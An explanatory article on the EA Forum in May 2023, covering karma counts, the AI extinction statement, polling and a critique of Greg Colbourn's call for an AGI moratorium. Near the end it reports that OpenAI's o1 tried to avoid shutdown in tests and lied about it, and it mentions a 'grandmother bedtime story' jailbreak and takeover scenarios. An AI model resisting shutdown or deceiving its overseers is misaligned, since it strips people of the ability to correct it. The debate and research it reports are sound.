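# The EA Forum in May 2023: the AI extinction statement and the debate over turning effective altruism towards AI risk

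## What was the EA Forum, and how much of it was about AI in May 2023?

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the main online discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and act on them. In May 2023 many of its users were arguing about artificial intelligence (AI), including whether it had become an emergency and whether the movement should shift its people, money and institutions towards it. The month began with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, leaving Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers, and ended with a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI.

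The philosopher William MacAskill, in *Effective Altruism*, calls the movement a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so a person can take part without believing that anyone has a duty to give. Much of the project consists of comparing problems to find those that are large, that few others work on, and that more effort could improve. Members call each broad problem a cause area. One is global health and development, with malaria prevention as its standard example. Another is animal welfare, which mostly concerns factory farms. A third is existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?* lists AI under existential risk, alongside pandemics, climate change and nuclear weapons. Some members work on none of these directly and instead build the movement itself by recruiting, running events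 or giving careers advice.

A donor to a malaria charity and an AI safety researcher can go to the same conference and read the same website while each suspects that the other's money would do more good elsewhere. Money and attention are limited, so arguing that AI is urgent soon leads to arguing about what to take from other causes.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit, runs the Forum. Its other work includes conferences, support for hundreds of student and city groups, and grants through EA Funds, according to CEA's *We're building a global network dedicated to doing good better*. In July 2023 the Forum's staff took questions from users in a thread, Lizka's *AMA* (2023). JP Addison, then interim head of the Forum team, put the team's budget at about $2 million a year, three quarters of it for eight full-time employees who did not spend all their time on the Forum. One user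 replied that this was a lot for "a glorified subreddit". Addison thought the Forum gave the team more influence over the movement's culture than anything else it had.

Anyone can open an account and post. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and each item's total, called karma, helps determine how prominently the site displays it. Users also earn karma from votes on what they write, and established users' votes count for more.

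### FTX, GPT-4 and the pause letter

In May 2023 the movement was poorer and less trusted than it had been a year before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was the movement's most famous donor, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. By August 2022, CEA alone had received nearly $14 million from FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for Effective Altruism*; only Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had given CEA more.

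Users held much of the inquest on the Forum, where they also argued about several other scandals that followed within weeks. Posts about the community took up so much of the front page that the staff gave them a separate section in February. In March, the staff collapsed that section by default, so readers had to click to see it (Lizka, Stenlund and colleagues, 2023, *Design changes & the community section (Forum update March 2023)*).

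OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public language model, on 14 March 2023. About a week later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of AI for about two decades, replied in *Time* that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs and said governments should be willing to enforce it by military force.

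AI safety became the most common topic of new posts in March 2023 and remained so for the rest of the year, according to *EA EDA* (2024), a user's analysis of the Forum's data for that year. *EA EDA* tentatively attributes the change to GPT-4 and the pause letter.

### Counting the posts of May

The EA Forum's monthly archive can be sorted by karma, and a copy saved in June 2025 lists the fifty highest-scoring posts from 1 to 30 May. It omits 31 May, but EA Forum listings for the turn of the month include three posts from that day that scored high enough for the top fifty: Geoffrey Miller's "A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development" (147 points), Matthew Barnett's "A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI" (96) and a piece on tobacco taxes (87). Adding them displaces the three lowest-scoring posts, two about animals and one about climate charities.

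The tally below is new and uses that corrected list, and nobody at the Forum has checked it. A post counts as about AI if AI is its main subject, whether it covers risk, policy, forecasts or careers. Posts on existential risk in general do not count.

| Posts of May 2023 | Number of posts | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest by karma | 10 | 2 |
| Fifty highest | 50 | 11 |
| Hundred highest | 100 | 27 |
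| Nearly all posts from 2–6, 9–13 and 19–27 May, whatever their score | 192 | about 52 |

The row for the hundred highest posts uses the list of places 51 to 100, with the same correction for 31 May. The last row comes from unranked listings of EA Forum posts from early May, the second week of May, and the overlapping periods of 19 to 23 May and 23 to 27 May.

Some of these classifications are debatable. Counting by title alone would give only eight AI posts in the top fifty, because the titles "The costs of caution", "Announcing Apollo Research" and "Seeking (Paid) Case Studies on Standards" do not mention AI. A broader count could reach thirteen by including a post on a research team's plans for existential risk and another on an audiobook about extreme future suffering. A transcript about funding for AI safety, with 104 points, is not counted because it was posted on the evening of 30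 April.

By any of these measures, AI took up roughly a quarter of the Forum, and a little less near the top. It was the largest single cause in the list, but far from a majority.

The AI posts were varied. The extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety posted on 30 May, got 428 points, the second-highest score of the month. A link to the pause letter in March had got 220, according to the EA Forum's *Public communication on AI safety*. Richard Ngo's careers advice for people who want to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a human can, came next with 211. The announcement of Apollo Research, a new AI safety organisation, got 158. Below Miller's post came an essay by Joe Carlsmith on how people should change their minds about AI risk (134), Kelsey Piper on what the world loses if AI development slows down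 (112), a survey of American public opinion (111) and quotations from a Senate hearing (105). The remaining AI posts were Holden Karnofsky's call for case studies on standards (99), Barnett's framework and an attempt to estimate the chance of an AI takeover from historical base rates (95).

The highest-scoring post, with 473 points, was the philosopher Peter Singer's announcement of *Animal Liberation Now*, a rewritten edition of his 1975 book that helped to start the modern animal movement. News that the US Supreme Court had upheld Proposition 12, a Californian law against selling meat and eggs from tightly confined animals, came fourth with 300 points, and a report of a cruelty lawsuit against a KFC supplier got 148. Seven of the fifty posts were about animals and eleven were about AI, and both groups had a median score of 112.

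Fewer of the posts were about global health. The charity evaluator GiveWell explained why it had paid for the rollout of a malaria vaccine (107), the tobacco piece only just qualified, and Charity Entrepreneurship, an organisation that helps people to found new charities, presented its latest group (133). *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, an earlier user's analysis, suggests that people who work on global development tend to publish on their own organisations' websites, so a low count on the Forum may be a poor measure of how much of that work was going on.

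The largest group, around twenty posts, was about the movement itself. Readers gave 304 points to a request not to organise votes, 215 to a hostile review of a book of essays against effective altruism, 170 to a post for people who find the movement's conferences emotionally hard, and 169 to the philosopher David Thorstad's update on a blog critical of the movement. They also gave 206 points to a post in which Edo Arad asked whether the community should put causes or members first, a question that bears directly on how far it should reorganise around AI.

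A few users were tired of AI as a topic. One asked authors to keep pessimistic AI posts actionable, and the request got 27 points. Another wrote a post called "I don't want to talk about ai", which got 7 points.

### How far to trust karma

Karma is a rough measure, partly because votes have different weights. According to the EA Forum's *Vote strength* page, an ordinary vote is worth one point, or two from a user with at least 1,000 karma, but a "strong" vote is worth from one to sixteen points. A strong vote from a user with 5,000 karma adds eight points. Eleven such votes, with none against, would have put a post into May's top fifty.

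Users argued about this system that same month in the comments on Lizka's *Please don't vote brigade* (2023), which warned people against asking colleagues or friends to vote a post up or down together. One commenter replied that weighted voting already confuses popularity on the Forum with expertise, since somebody who earns karma by writing about existential risk can then cast heavy votes on animal advocacy. Jason, a prolific commenter, defended the weights, arguing that most votes are ordinary ones and that only a few dozen users had more than 5,000 karma. Both points seem right, but an outsider cannot see whether the users with heavy votes leaned towards AI.

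The scores also include votes cast after May 2023, since readers can keep voting for years. Between copies of the EA Forum listings saved in May 2024 and July 2025, Karnofsky's post rose from 92 to 99, and a sceptical post on AGI by a user called titotal rose from 46 to 59. Most others moved by a point or two. Changes of this size can move a post into the top hundred, as probably happened with titotal's, but they are too small to affect the top places.

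More serious, to my mind's eye of any careful reader, is that some subjects attract votes more easily than others.

The Forum's staff let users hide community posts from the archive partly because, Lizka and colleagues wrote, lists sorted by karma seemed to give people a wrong idea of what the movement cares about. Lizka later compared posts that were, by personal judgement, of similar quality, and found that those about the community averaged around 100 points and the others around 80. The older analysis, *EA Forum's interest in cause areas over time*, found that posts criticising effective altruism got the most votes and posts on particular causes the fewest. Its explanation is that every reader has a view on the community, while few know enough to judge a detailed study of one cause.

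That would hold down the scores of AI posts along with those on malaria or hens. But AI posts may suffer less from it. *EA EDA* points out that forming a strong opinion about AI takes far less preparation than forming a view on the statistics of a nutrition trial. On the other hand, AI safety researchers did much of their talking elsewhere, above all on LessWrong, a sister site that shares the Forum's software. It is hard to tell how these effects balance, so a gap of a few percentage points between AI's share of posts and its share of the top fifty is not worth explaining.

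Voting for a post also doesn't necessarily mean supporting a policy. In a thread called *How do you decide between upvoting and strong upvoting?*, one user describes voting for whatever adds to the discussion. Another votes for well-made points they agree with, and sometimes to support a person strategically. Affection for Singer probably accounts for a good deal of his 473 points. Among the AI posts, readers gave high scores to Piper's on the downsides of delay and Miller's on a public backlash that might cause delay. Greg Colbourn's "AGI rising", which urged readers to treat AI as an acute emergency, got 68 points and finished outside the top seventy. titotal's case against AI doom got 71.

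## How did the Forum receive Hinton's departure and the extinction statement?

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, in an interview with the *New York Times*. Hinton had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for work on neural networks. He told the newspaper that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. He had already shortened his estimate by March, when he told CBS that general-purpose AI might be 20 years off or less (Prakash 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*).

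He also said companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". He expected the competition between Google and Microsoft to become a worldwide race that only worldwide regulation could stop. But he doubted that regulation would work, because nobody can tell whether a company or a country is developing AI in secret.

The newspaper's account gave the impression that Hinton had quit to criticise Google. He corrected this, saying he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had behaved very responsibly.

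On the Forum, a post linking to the interview got 43 karma and three comments. One commenter thought it could be really valuable for Hinton to talk for three hours or more with Paul Christiano or another experienced researcher in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Another passed on Hinton's correction, and the third linked to an earlier interview. This was a small response to a big story, but the post was almost entirely extracts from the article and gave readers little to argue with. In "AGI rising", Greg Colbourn took the departure as a sign of momentum.

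### A statement of 22 words

Four weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement with Hinton's name at the top of a long list of signatories. The center is a San Francisco nonprofit that does research and advocacy on large-scale risks from AI. The statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..."

More than 350 people had signed by that day, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists professors at Chinese universities, a former president of Estonia, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who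 wrote the standard textbook on AI.

The organisers deliberately kept the statement short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that a menu of 30 possible interventions would have diluted the message. Hendrycks wanted a sentence that experts could sign even if they disagreed about which risks mattered or what to do about them, and called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. The statement was also meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, according to a preamble quoted in the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). On the Forum, the organisers added that they hoped to move extinction risk further into the Overton window, the range of ideas considered acceptable in public discussion.

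The statement's brevity also let people sign it for different reasons. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, saw the headlines, and wrote two days later that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had taken the statement to mean that AI belonged in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and had paid too little attention to the word "extinction". He concluded that he should stop signing group statements.

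Schneier was one of hundreds of signatories, but he agreed with *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a rebuttal that Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) published on the same day as the statement. In a passage that Schneier quotes, they guessed that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. If so, they argued, the harms that AI was already doing deserved more weight. The list of signatories is good evidence that many eminent people wanted AI taken seriously, but much weaker evidence of how likely or how imminent they thought extinction was.

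### The comment thread

The Forum announcement drew 28 comments, many of them simply thanks. One commenter thought the world had probably become "a much safer place as a result". Another preferred the statement in some ways to the pause letter, because a list of well-known people is easier to verify and a single simple claim keeps the discussion on topic.

The longest exchange was about climate change. One commenter was surprised that the statement left it out, because they thought it was the one major risk the world was handling well. They did not find it very reassuring to promise AI the same attention as pandemics and nuclear war, which they considered badly neglected. Someone replied that AI is more like pandemics and nuclear war than climate change, because fewer actors are involved and the disaster could be abrupt. Others defended the omission as tactical. One wrote that in the United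 States, a comparison with climate change would draw attacks from the left for belittling the climate and from the right for inventing another fake crisis. Another thought that many people who would sign the existing statement would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change.

Later research gives the tacticians some support. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Moss and Sleegers (2023) asked Americans who rejected the statement for their reasons. The most common reason, given by 36%, was that other priorities mattered more, and climate change came up particularly often. Explicitly comparing AI with climate change might have provoked more of these objections. But people raised climate change even though the statement left it out, and some may have objected because it was missing.

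Commenters were puzzled that no leader from Meta had signed, including Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award. One user asked how much to read into this and whether company rules might have stopped people from signing. Another thought LeCun's arguments were poor and feared that he was setting Meta's safety policy. Elon Musk's absence was more puzzling, since he had signed the pause letter and had talked about the danger for years. Users suggested that the organisers might have failed to reach him, or might not have asked him because he was too controversial, but nobody in the thread knew.

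### Who stood to gain?

A more serious objection, made outside the Forum, was that the statement was an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. One commenter reported that the statement had reached the front page of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and that the top two comments there made this objection. Another user saw the same reaction under a *Financial Times* article. A third later quoted a *Telegraph* column, which explained that large companies can afford to comply with heavy regulation, but the expense may put a new competitor out of business.

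One user replied that this makes no sense for academics, who were most of the signatories, and linked to a chart by Haydn Belfield, an existential risk researcher, that demonstrated the point. Another user had been making the same argument elsewhere and had come across what they considered a good rejoinder, that professors may gain too because talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms that they contribute to and could do something about. On this view, professors can respond to the risk of extinction by signing a statement and carrying on as before.

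Belfield's count is good evidence against the view that the list was an industry production. It doesn't address the narrower suspicion that three chief executives signed for their own reasons and borrowed the professors' credibility. Altman had given some grounds for that suspicion. Roose reports that Altman supported making the developers of the largest models obtain a government licence, which is the sort of rule the columnist had in mind. According to DW, he had also threatened to take OpenAI out of Europe over the European Union's planned AI rules, before partly retracting the threat. A company bent on regulatory capture would welcome the rules it proposed and resist those that others wrote, but so would a company that honestly thought the European rules were bad.

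The charge against the professors is easier to check, at least in aggregate. *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, a later Forum post, looks at the policies governments adopted after extinction risk became prominent, search interest, funding for organisations that work on present harms, and the Twitter followings of AI ethics advocates. It also considers parallels from environmentalism. The author found no sign of much distraction but thought none of the evidence conclusive, and eventually decided that the question didn't matter, because people who agreed about the size of the risks would have nothing left to argue about.

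One commenter asked the organisers how the community should follow up, but nobody answered in the thread. The Center for AI Safety came closest to replying a week later, when it posted its newsletter on the Forum. The center now backed several proposals from the AI ethics community, including legal liability for developers whose systems cause harm, and hoped to build a broad coalition around them.

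### Did opinion move?

Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit with roots in effective altruism, polled US adults before and after these events. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), published in May, reports the first poll, of 2,444 adults in April. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) reports the second, of 2,407 adults on 2 and 3 June, just after the statement. Both samples came from an online panel, and the researchers adjusted the results to match the US adult population.

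| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Pause some kinds of AI research? | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| April 2023 | Regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines? | 70% yes, 21% no |
| April 2023 | Likeliest cause of human extinction | Nuclear war 42%, AI 4% |
| June 2023 | Agree with the extinction statement? | 59% agree, 26% disagree |
| June 2023 | Chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 | Median 15%, most common answer about 1% |

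Most Americans agreed with the statement when shown it. Elsey and Moss warn that this agreement may not extend to any particular policy, and that people who give a probability may not understand what it implies. The mean estimate of the risk was 26%, but a minority of very high answers raised it, and 13% of respondents put the risk at zero.

Both polls also asked how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, which allows a rough comparison of before and after May. Everyday worry barely changed, even though Hinton's interview and the statement had made front pages around the world. In April, 71% worried a little at most, compared with 68% in June. A randomly chosen American in June would be more worried than one in April 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

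Worry did rise later. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence wave 2* found that 56% of respondents worried at most a little. But that survey came two years after the statement, and the AI products people had used in the meantime are at least as likely a cause of the rise as the statement is. Worry also hasn't made AI a political priority. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct and 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

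The statement more likely had an effect on politicians. The Center for AI Safety cited Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, who shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". It also cited a White House research plan that called for work on existential risk, only months after the president's press secretary had laughed at the idea. But Lazar and colleagues had already mentioned a White House strategy document and Downing Street's interest on the day the statement came out. Official attitudes were already shifting before the 22-word statement was published, though it probably added to the shift.

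In June Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had long worked on existential risk at Cambridge, urged caution in a Forum post. He worried that the publicity had been "too successful too soon". He estimated that AI capable of causing extinction was more than ten years away, and possibly much more. If he was right, by 2028 the public would have seen the benefits of AI and some of the ordinary harms that AI ethics researchers had predicted, but no catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly just as the real danger was approaching. He advised people to say plainly that nobody knew when such AI might arrive, to avoid gloating, and to work with the ethics researchers, who might well appear to have been right. He also doubted that most AI researchers agreed with the statement, despite the list of signatories.

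A commenter replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years away, AI would be doing impressive things by 2033 and people would expect more, so few would accuse anyone of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh called this a strong counter-argument and thought it plausible or even likely. Another commenter was less reassured, expecting that impressive and useful systems would look harmless and that people would say the doomers had slowed down something wonderful. It is not yet 2033, but by late 2026 the first commenter's forecast looks better. The company heads who signed in 2023 have become more insistent about the danger, and they would have less reason than anyone to keep repeating the warning if it had become embarrassing.

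### What the signatories did next

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, released another short statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell all signed it (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the new statement as building on earlier letters, including the center's own.

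Almost 65,000 people eventually signed, according to the Future of Life Institute, among them researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute singled out the company executives Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang, but not Altman, Hassabis or Amodei. Hendrycks had been right that specifics would lose signatures. The academics' decision to sign also weakens the rejoinder to Belfield, since a ban would close off a line of research in their own field, though they did no more than sign.

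On 30 November 2026, two of the three chief executives made their own proposals. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards in place before each increase. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

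Amodei had published an essay in September calling for a slowdown, and he followed it with principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside the companies with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Anthropic had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling this delay very substantial in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

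Someone who suspected regulatory capture in 2023 could find more grounds for suspicion in these proposals. Audits and resident evaluators cost money that Anthropic has and a start-up may not, and limits that the leading companies negotiate among themselves could protect them from one another. The speed limit and the delay fit the charge less well, because both would most restrict whichever company is in front, and a company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have no reason to hold back its own next model. The charge is still a good reason to read each proposed rule closely, but it is now a weaker explanation of why these people signed in 2023.

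They still do not support stopping, however. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants to pause as soon as possible and then seriously try to negotiate an international deal.

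## Did the case for dropping other work to stop AGI hold up?

On 2 May 2023, the day after Hinton's interview appeared, Greg Colbourn published "AGI rising", which asked effective altruists to drop everything else until the world had stopped building AGI. Colbourn was well known in the movement for founding the EA Hotel (now CEEALAR), which houses people working on effective altruist projects. He wrote the post in about two days and urged readers to work just as quickly. The post drew 35 comments.

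### From GPT-4 to a moratorium

Colbourn thought GPT-4 already used language about as well as a person does. It could not do much by itself, but programmers were connecting language models to planning software and to plugins, which let a model operate other programs. AutoGPT, a popular experiment that spring, had a model set itself tasks and work through them. Colbourn wrote that with planning and tools added, there might be no "secret sauce" left to find.

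He then argued that neither computing power nor data would hold the technology back. He estimated that training GPT-4 had taken about 10^25 arithmetic operations over roughly 10^7 seconds (four months), or 10^18 operations a second. He reckoned that there were enough chips for a hundred times that rate, at a cost of about $10 billion, which Google or Microsoft could afford. He also calculated that three billion Android phones, each recording 3,300 words a day, would gather about 10 trillion words daily, and that a hundred days of recording would produce roughly a thousand times GPT-4's training data.

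Colbourn then described a takeoff in which GPT-4 would help people build a better model, which would help build its own successor within weeks. The generation after that might take days and the next one hours, with machines directing the work by then. In his view, alignment research was years behind, so nobody would be able to control the result. He thought the world might have only months to prevent this, though in a footnote he quoted a Facebook post that estimated two to five years.

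His demands were:

- a global pause on training models larger than GPT-4, and possibly a return to the level of GPT-3;
- strictly enforced limits on computing power and data until more powerful systems were "100% aligned", so that no prompt could make them misbehave;
- a public outcry by more than 100 million people around the world.

He wanted the UN Security Council to take charge and governments to treat AI chips like uranium. He urged readers to lobby politicians, organise petitions and demonstrations, consider civil disobedience, give money to campaign groups and press their employers to take a position. He advised newcomers to alignment research to switch to advocacy unless they were geniuses or had a significant new idea, because he thought they no longer had time to become useful. He planned to sell a significant fraction of his own assets to fund the campaign. Once a pause was in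 place, he said, everyone could relax a little and go back to what they had been doing.

### Why 90%?

Colbourn put P(doom|AGI), the probability of an existential catastrophe if somebody builds AGI, at about 90%. He defended this figure in a companion post, *P(doom|AGI) is high*, which got 13 karma and 28 comments. Two weeks earlier, in *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) had asked people who put the probability at 1% to 10% what they expected to happen in the other 90% to 99% of cases. None of the answers satisfied him, and he now offered up to $1,000 for a detailed technical argument that the risk was 10% or less.

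The companion post names four unsolved problems: specifying the right goals for an AI (outer alignment), getting the AI to adopt them (inner alignment), preventing people from misusing AI, and keeping a world with many powerful AIs stable. Colbourn thinks that failing at any one of these is enough to cause a catastrophe, and that the solutions must be flawless once AI is smarter than people. OpenAI had advertised a 29% improvement in GPT-4's alignment, but users could still get a recipe for napalm by asking for it as a grandmother's bedtime story.

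The estimated chance of doom depends heavily on how the problem is set up. Suppose each of the four problems has a 56% chance of being solved in time, independently of the others. The chance of solving all four is 0.56^4, or about 10%, which leaves a 90% chance of doom. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on AI risk put the chance of doom at or below 10% according to one commenter, instead multiplied the probabilities of several steps that must all happen before a catastrophe. Six steps with a 68% chance each also come to about 10%, but here 10% is the chance of doom. The 56% and 68% are invented, and both express moderate uncertainty. They lead to opposite results because Colbourn requires everything to go right for people to survive, while Carlsmith requires a series of things to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen.

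The same commenter asked Colbourn to justify his choice. To do that, Colbourn needed to show that failing at one problem would probably be fatal even if people solved the other three. He replied that obviously none of the four was close to being solved. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether an imperfect solution would kill everyone, which was the point in dispute. The commenter also thought it unfair to demand a detailed technical argument for a low number when nobody had one for a high number. Colbourn conceded elsewhere in the thread that the post needed a rewrite.

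titotal, the sceptic whose post on AGI the Forum's readers had scored more highly, objected that conquering the world is extremely hard, especially for a machine whose enemies can inspect its brain throughout its plotting. Colbourn replied that researchers could see the numbers inside a model but understood very little of what they meant. He added that an AI didn't need to be nearly omnipotent, because human-level hackers, copied a million times and running a million times faster, could destroy civilisation. Another user thought that even partial access would help, as live data from an opposing general's brain would help an army.

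titotal gave a fuller case on 30 May in "The bullseye framework". People who expect doom often say that safe goals are a tiny target among all the goals an AI might have. titotal answered that developers aim at the target, and that the ability to defeat humanity is a small target too. Early rogue AIs would therefore probably be fallible and beatable, and their failures would warn everyone. Colbourn's reply to a similar argument was that people must get alignment right on the first try with a truly dangerous system, and that OpenAI had spent six months on GPT-4 without managing it on a weak one.

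One commenter asked why Colbourn insisted on a 90% risk of extinction, since a 10% risk would justify drastic action and was much easier to defend. Colbourn said he believed the higher number. He also thought the lower one had failed to move the AI companies, whose leaders seemed willing to accept a 10% risk for a 90% chance of utopia. With 8 billion people in the world, expected deaths are 800 million at a 10% risk and 7.2 billion at 90%. He called it suicidal to gamble at a 90% risk.

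In his May essay, "Predictable updating about AI risk", Carlsmith suggests a different response to a shock like GPT-4. He argues that people who expect to be more frightened when they see advanced AI up close should be more frightened already. A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so someone who puts the risk at 1% now cannot give more than a 2% chance to putting it at 50% later. The same rule is a reason not to raise one's estimate sharply with each new model, if the model is roughly what one expected.

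### Was a moratorium the best use of the next hour?

The figure of 7.2 billion deaths measures what is at stake, but it isn't enough to decide what anyone should do. A moratorium campaign that lowered the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives in expectation, whether the risk started at 10% or at 90%. Another project that lowered the risk by twice as much for the same money and effort would save 16 million and be the better choice. Colbourn therefore needed to show that a moratorium campaign would do more than the alternatives. He argued that it would because alignment researchers had run out of time, so the whole case for dropping other safety work depended on the speed of the takeoff.

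A commenter called Magnus disputed that premise. This was almost certainly Magnus Vinding, whose EA Forum profile describes work on reducing extreme suffering. Vinding pointed out that hardware progress had slowed, and doubted that better software alone could make it explosively fast. He argued that companies could afford a bigger model, but this did not show that the model would set off a runaway process. He also said it was not clear that recordings of phone conversations would make a model much better at writing code.

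Colbourn replied that people who wanted to gamble on systems a hundred times larger should have to prove them safe. That is a reasonable standard for regulating a company, but it gives a volunteer no reason to think a takeoff is months away. He later gave a good answer about data, citing an estimate by the research group Epoch that there was only a 20% chance of a shortage significantly slowing the growth of AI training by 2040.

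Vinding also thought that marginal effort might do more elsewhere, for example on safeguards against the worst outcomes in case the attempt to slow AI failed. Cooperating with AI companies might achieve more than confronting them, and a campaign could provoke a backlash from people who want faster technology. Colbourn asked for ten alternatives and said the situation was simple: either researchers solved alignment in time, or the world paused. Vinding was right that the post hadn't compared the options, and never claimed to know that another was better. In a later essay, *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding shares the advocates' sense of urgency but doubts their assumption that a future under human control would obviously be far better.

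On LessWrong, where Colbourn had posted the same text, a reader downvoted it, fearing that people would start "flailing", or taking hurried action that makes matters worse. They could, for example, spread bad arguments or turn AI safety into a partisan issue. The reader invoked the unilateralist's curse, a problem that arises when each member of a group can take an action alone. If ten people consider a harmful stunt and each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it helpful, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. Colbourn answered that no group of activists could do as much damage as the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic already had. Even if he was right, that damage would not justify activists causing more.

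A second LessWrong reader checked two papers Colbourn had linked as signs of accelerating research. In one, researchers used GPT-4 to search for neural network designs on very small sets of images. In the other, researchers combined GPT-4 with a classical planner for tasks like rearranging blocks on a table. The reader thought that neither paper brought a self-improving AI much closer, and that including so many weak points made the strong ones harder to notice. Colbourn said the danger was in what people would do next. By then the post's score had fallen to −5 within an hour, though it later recovered to 13. He accused LessWrong of preferring to "lie down and be paperclipped" rather than act.

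Some Forum users wanted the campaign but thought it was unprepared. One asked for an agreed strategy and for messages tested on small groups, and warned that activists might end up talking only to one another, as many vegan activists do. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, replied that nobody can predict which messages will catch on, so it was better to let many people try. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group, said there was basically only one paper on how to regulate a pause. Colbourn added a request for more such papers to his list.

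This was a serious gap. Colbourn rightly argued that enforcement would be easier because few companies make advanced chips or own large data centres. But a limit on computing power weakens as programmers learn to do more with less, and Colbourn imagined a future in which a laptop could end the world. He therefore also wanted a taboo on AGI, like the one on human cloning. Miller made the fuller case for a taboo in a post on moral backlash, arguing that public disgust could drive talent and investment away from AI, perhaps faster than any law.

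### The forecasts three and a half years later

There was no moratorium or catastrophe in the months that followed. Developers built models much larger than GPT-4, then agents that carry out long tasks on their own. AI now does a growing share of AI research.

Colbourn was right that computing power would not soon run out and that companies would pay for it. A shortage of data didn't stop them either. He was broadly right about agents, although adding a planner to GPT-4 was not enough. AutoGPT itself achieved little, and agents became dependable only with later models that developers had trained for the purpose. The LessWrong reader who examined his two papers read them more accurately than he did. But when Colbourn asked what would happen once such work was massively scaled up, the reader answered "Probably nothing, honestly," and Colbourn's sense of where research was going proved better.

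Vinding was right about the takeoff. Colbourn expected successive generations of AI to arrive in weeks, days and then hours, but they still take months, even with AI helping to build them. At the end of May 2023 he wrote that AGI was possible that year. He also thought that systems only a generation or two beyond GPT-4 might take enough power for people to lose control of the future, but several generations have followed without this happening. The takeoff he described did not start from GPT-4, though AI research may yet speed up enough to produce it.

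This undermines his practical advice more than his general worry. Someone who ignored him in May 2023 and began to study alignment has had three and a half years, long enough to learn the field and do useful work in it. Dropping everything for a few months is also a much smaller sacrifice than dropping it for years, and a malaria researcher or animal advocate who followed his advice fully would still not have returned to their earlier work.

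Colbourn's claim that alignment was behind has held up well. No company has met his standard of a model that no prompt can make misbehave, and in December 2024 he posted reports that OpenAI's o1 model had tried to avoid being shut down during tests and had lied about it. But this evidence also fits titotal's expectation that AIs would misbehave while people could still catch them. titotal's suspicion that AGI was decades away has held up much less well.

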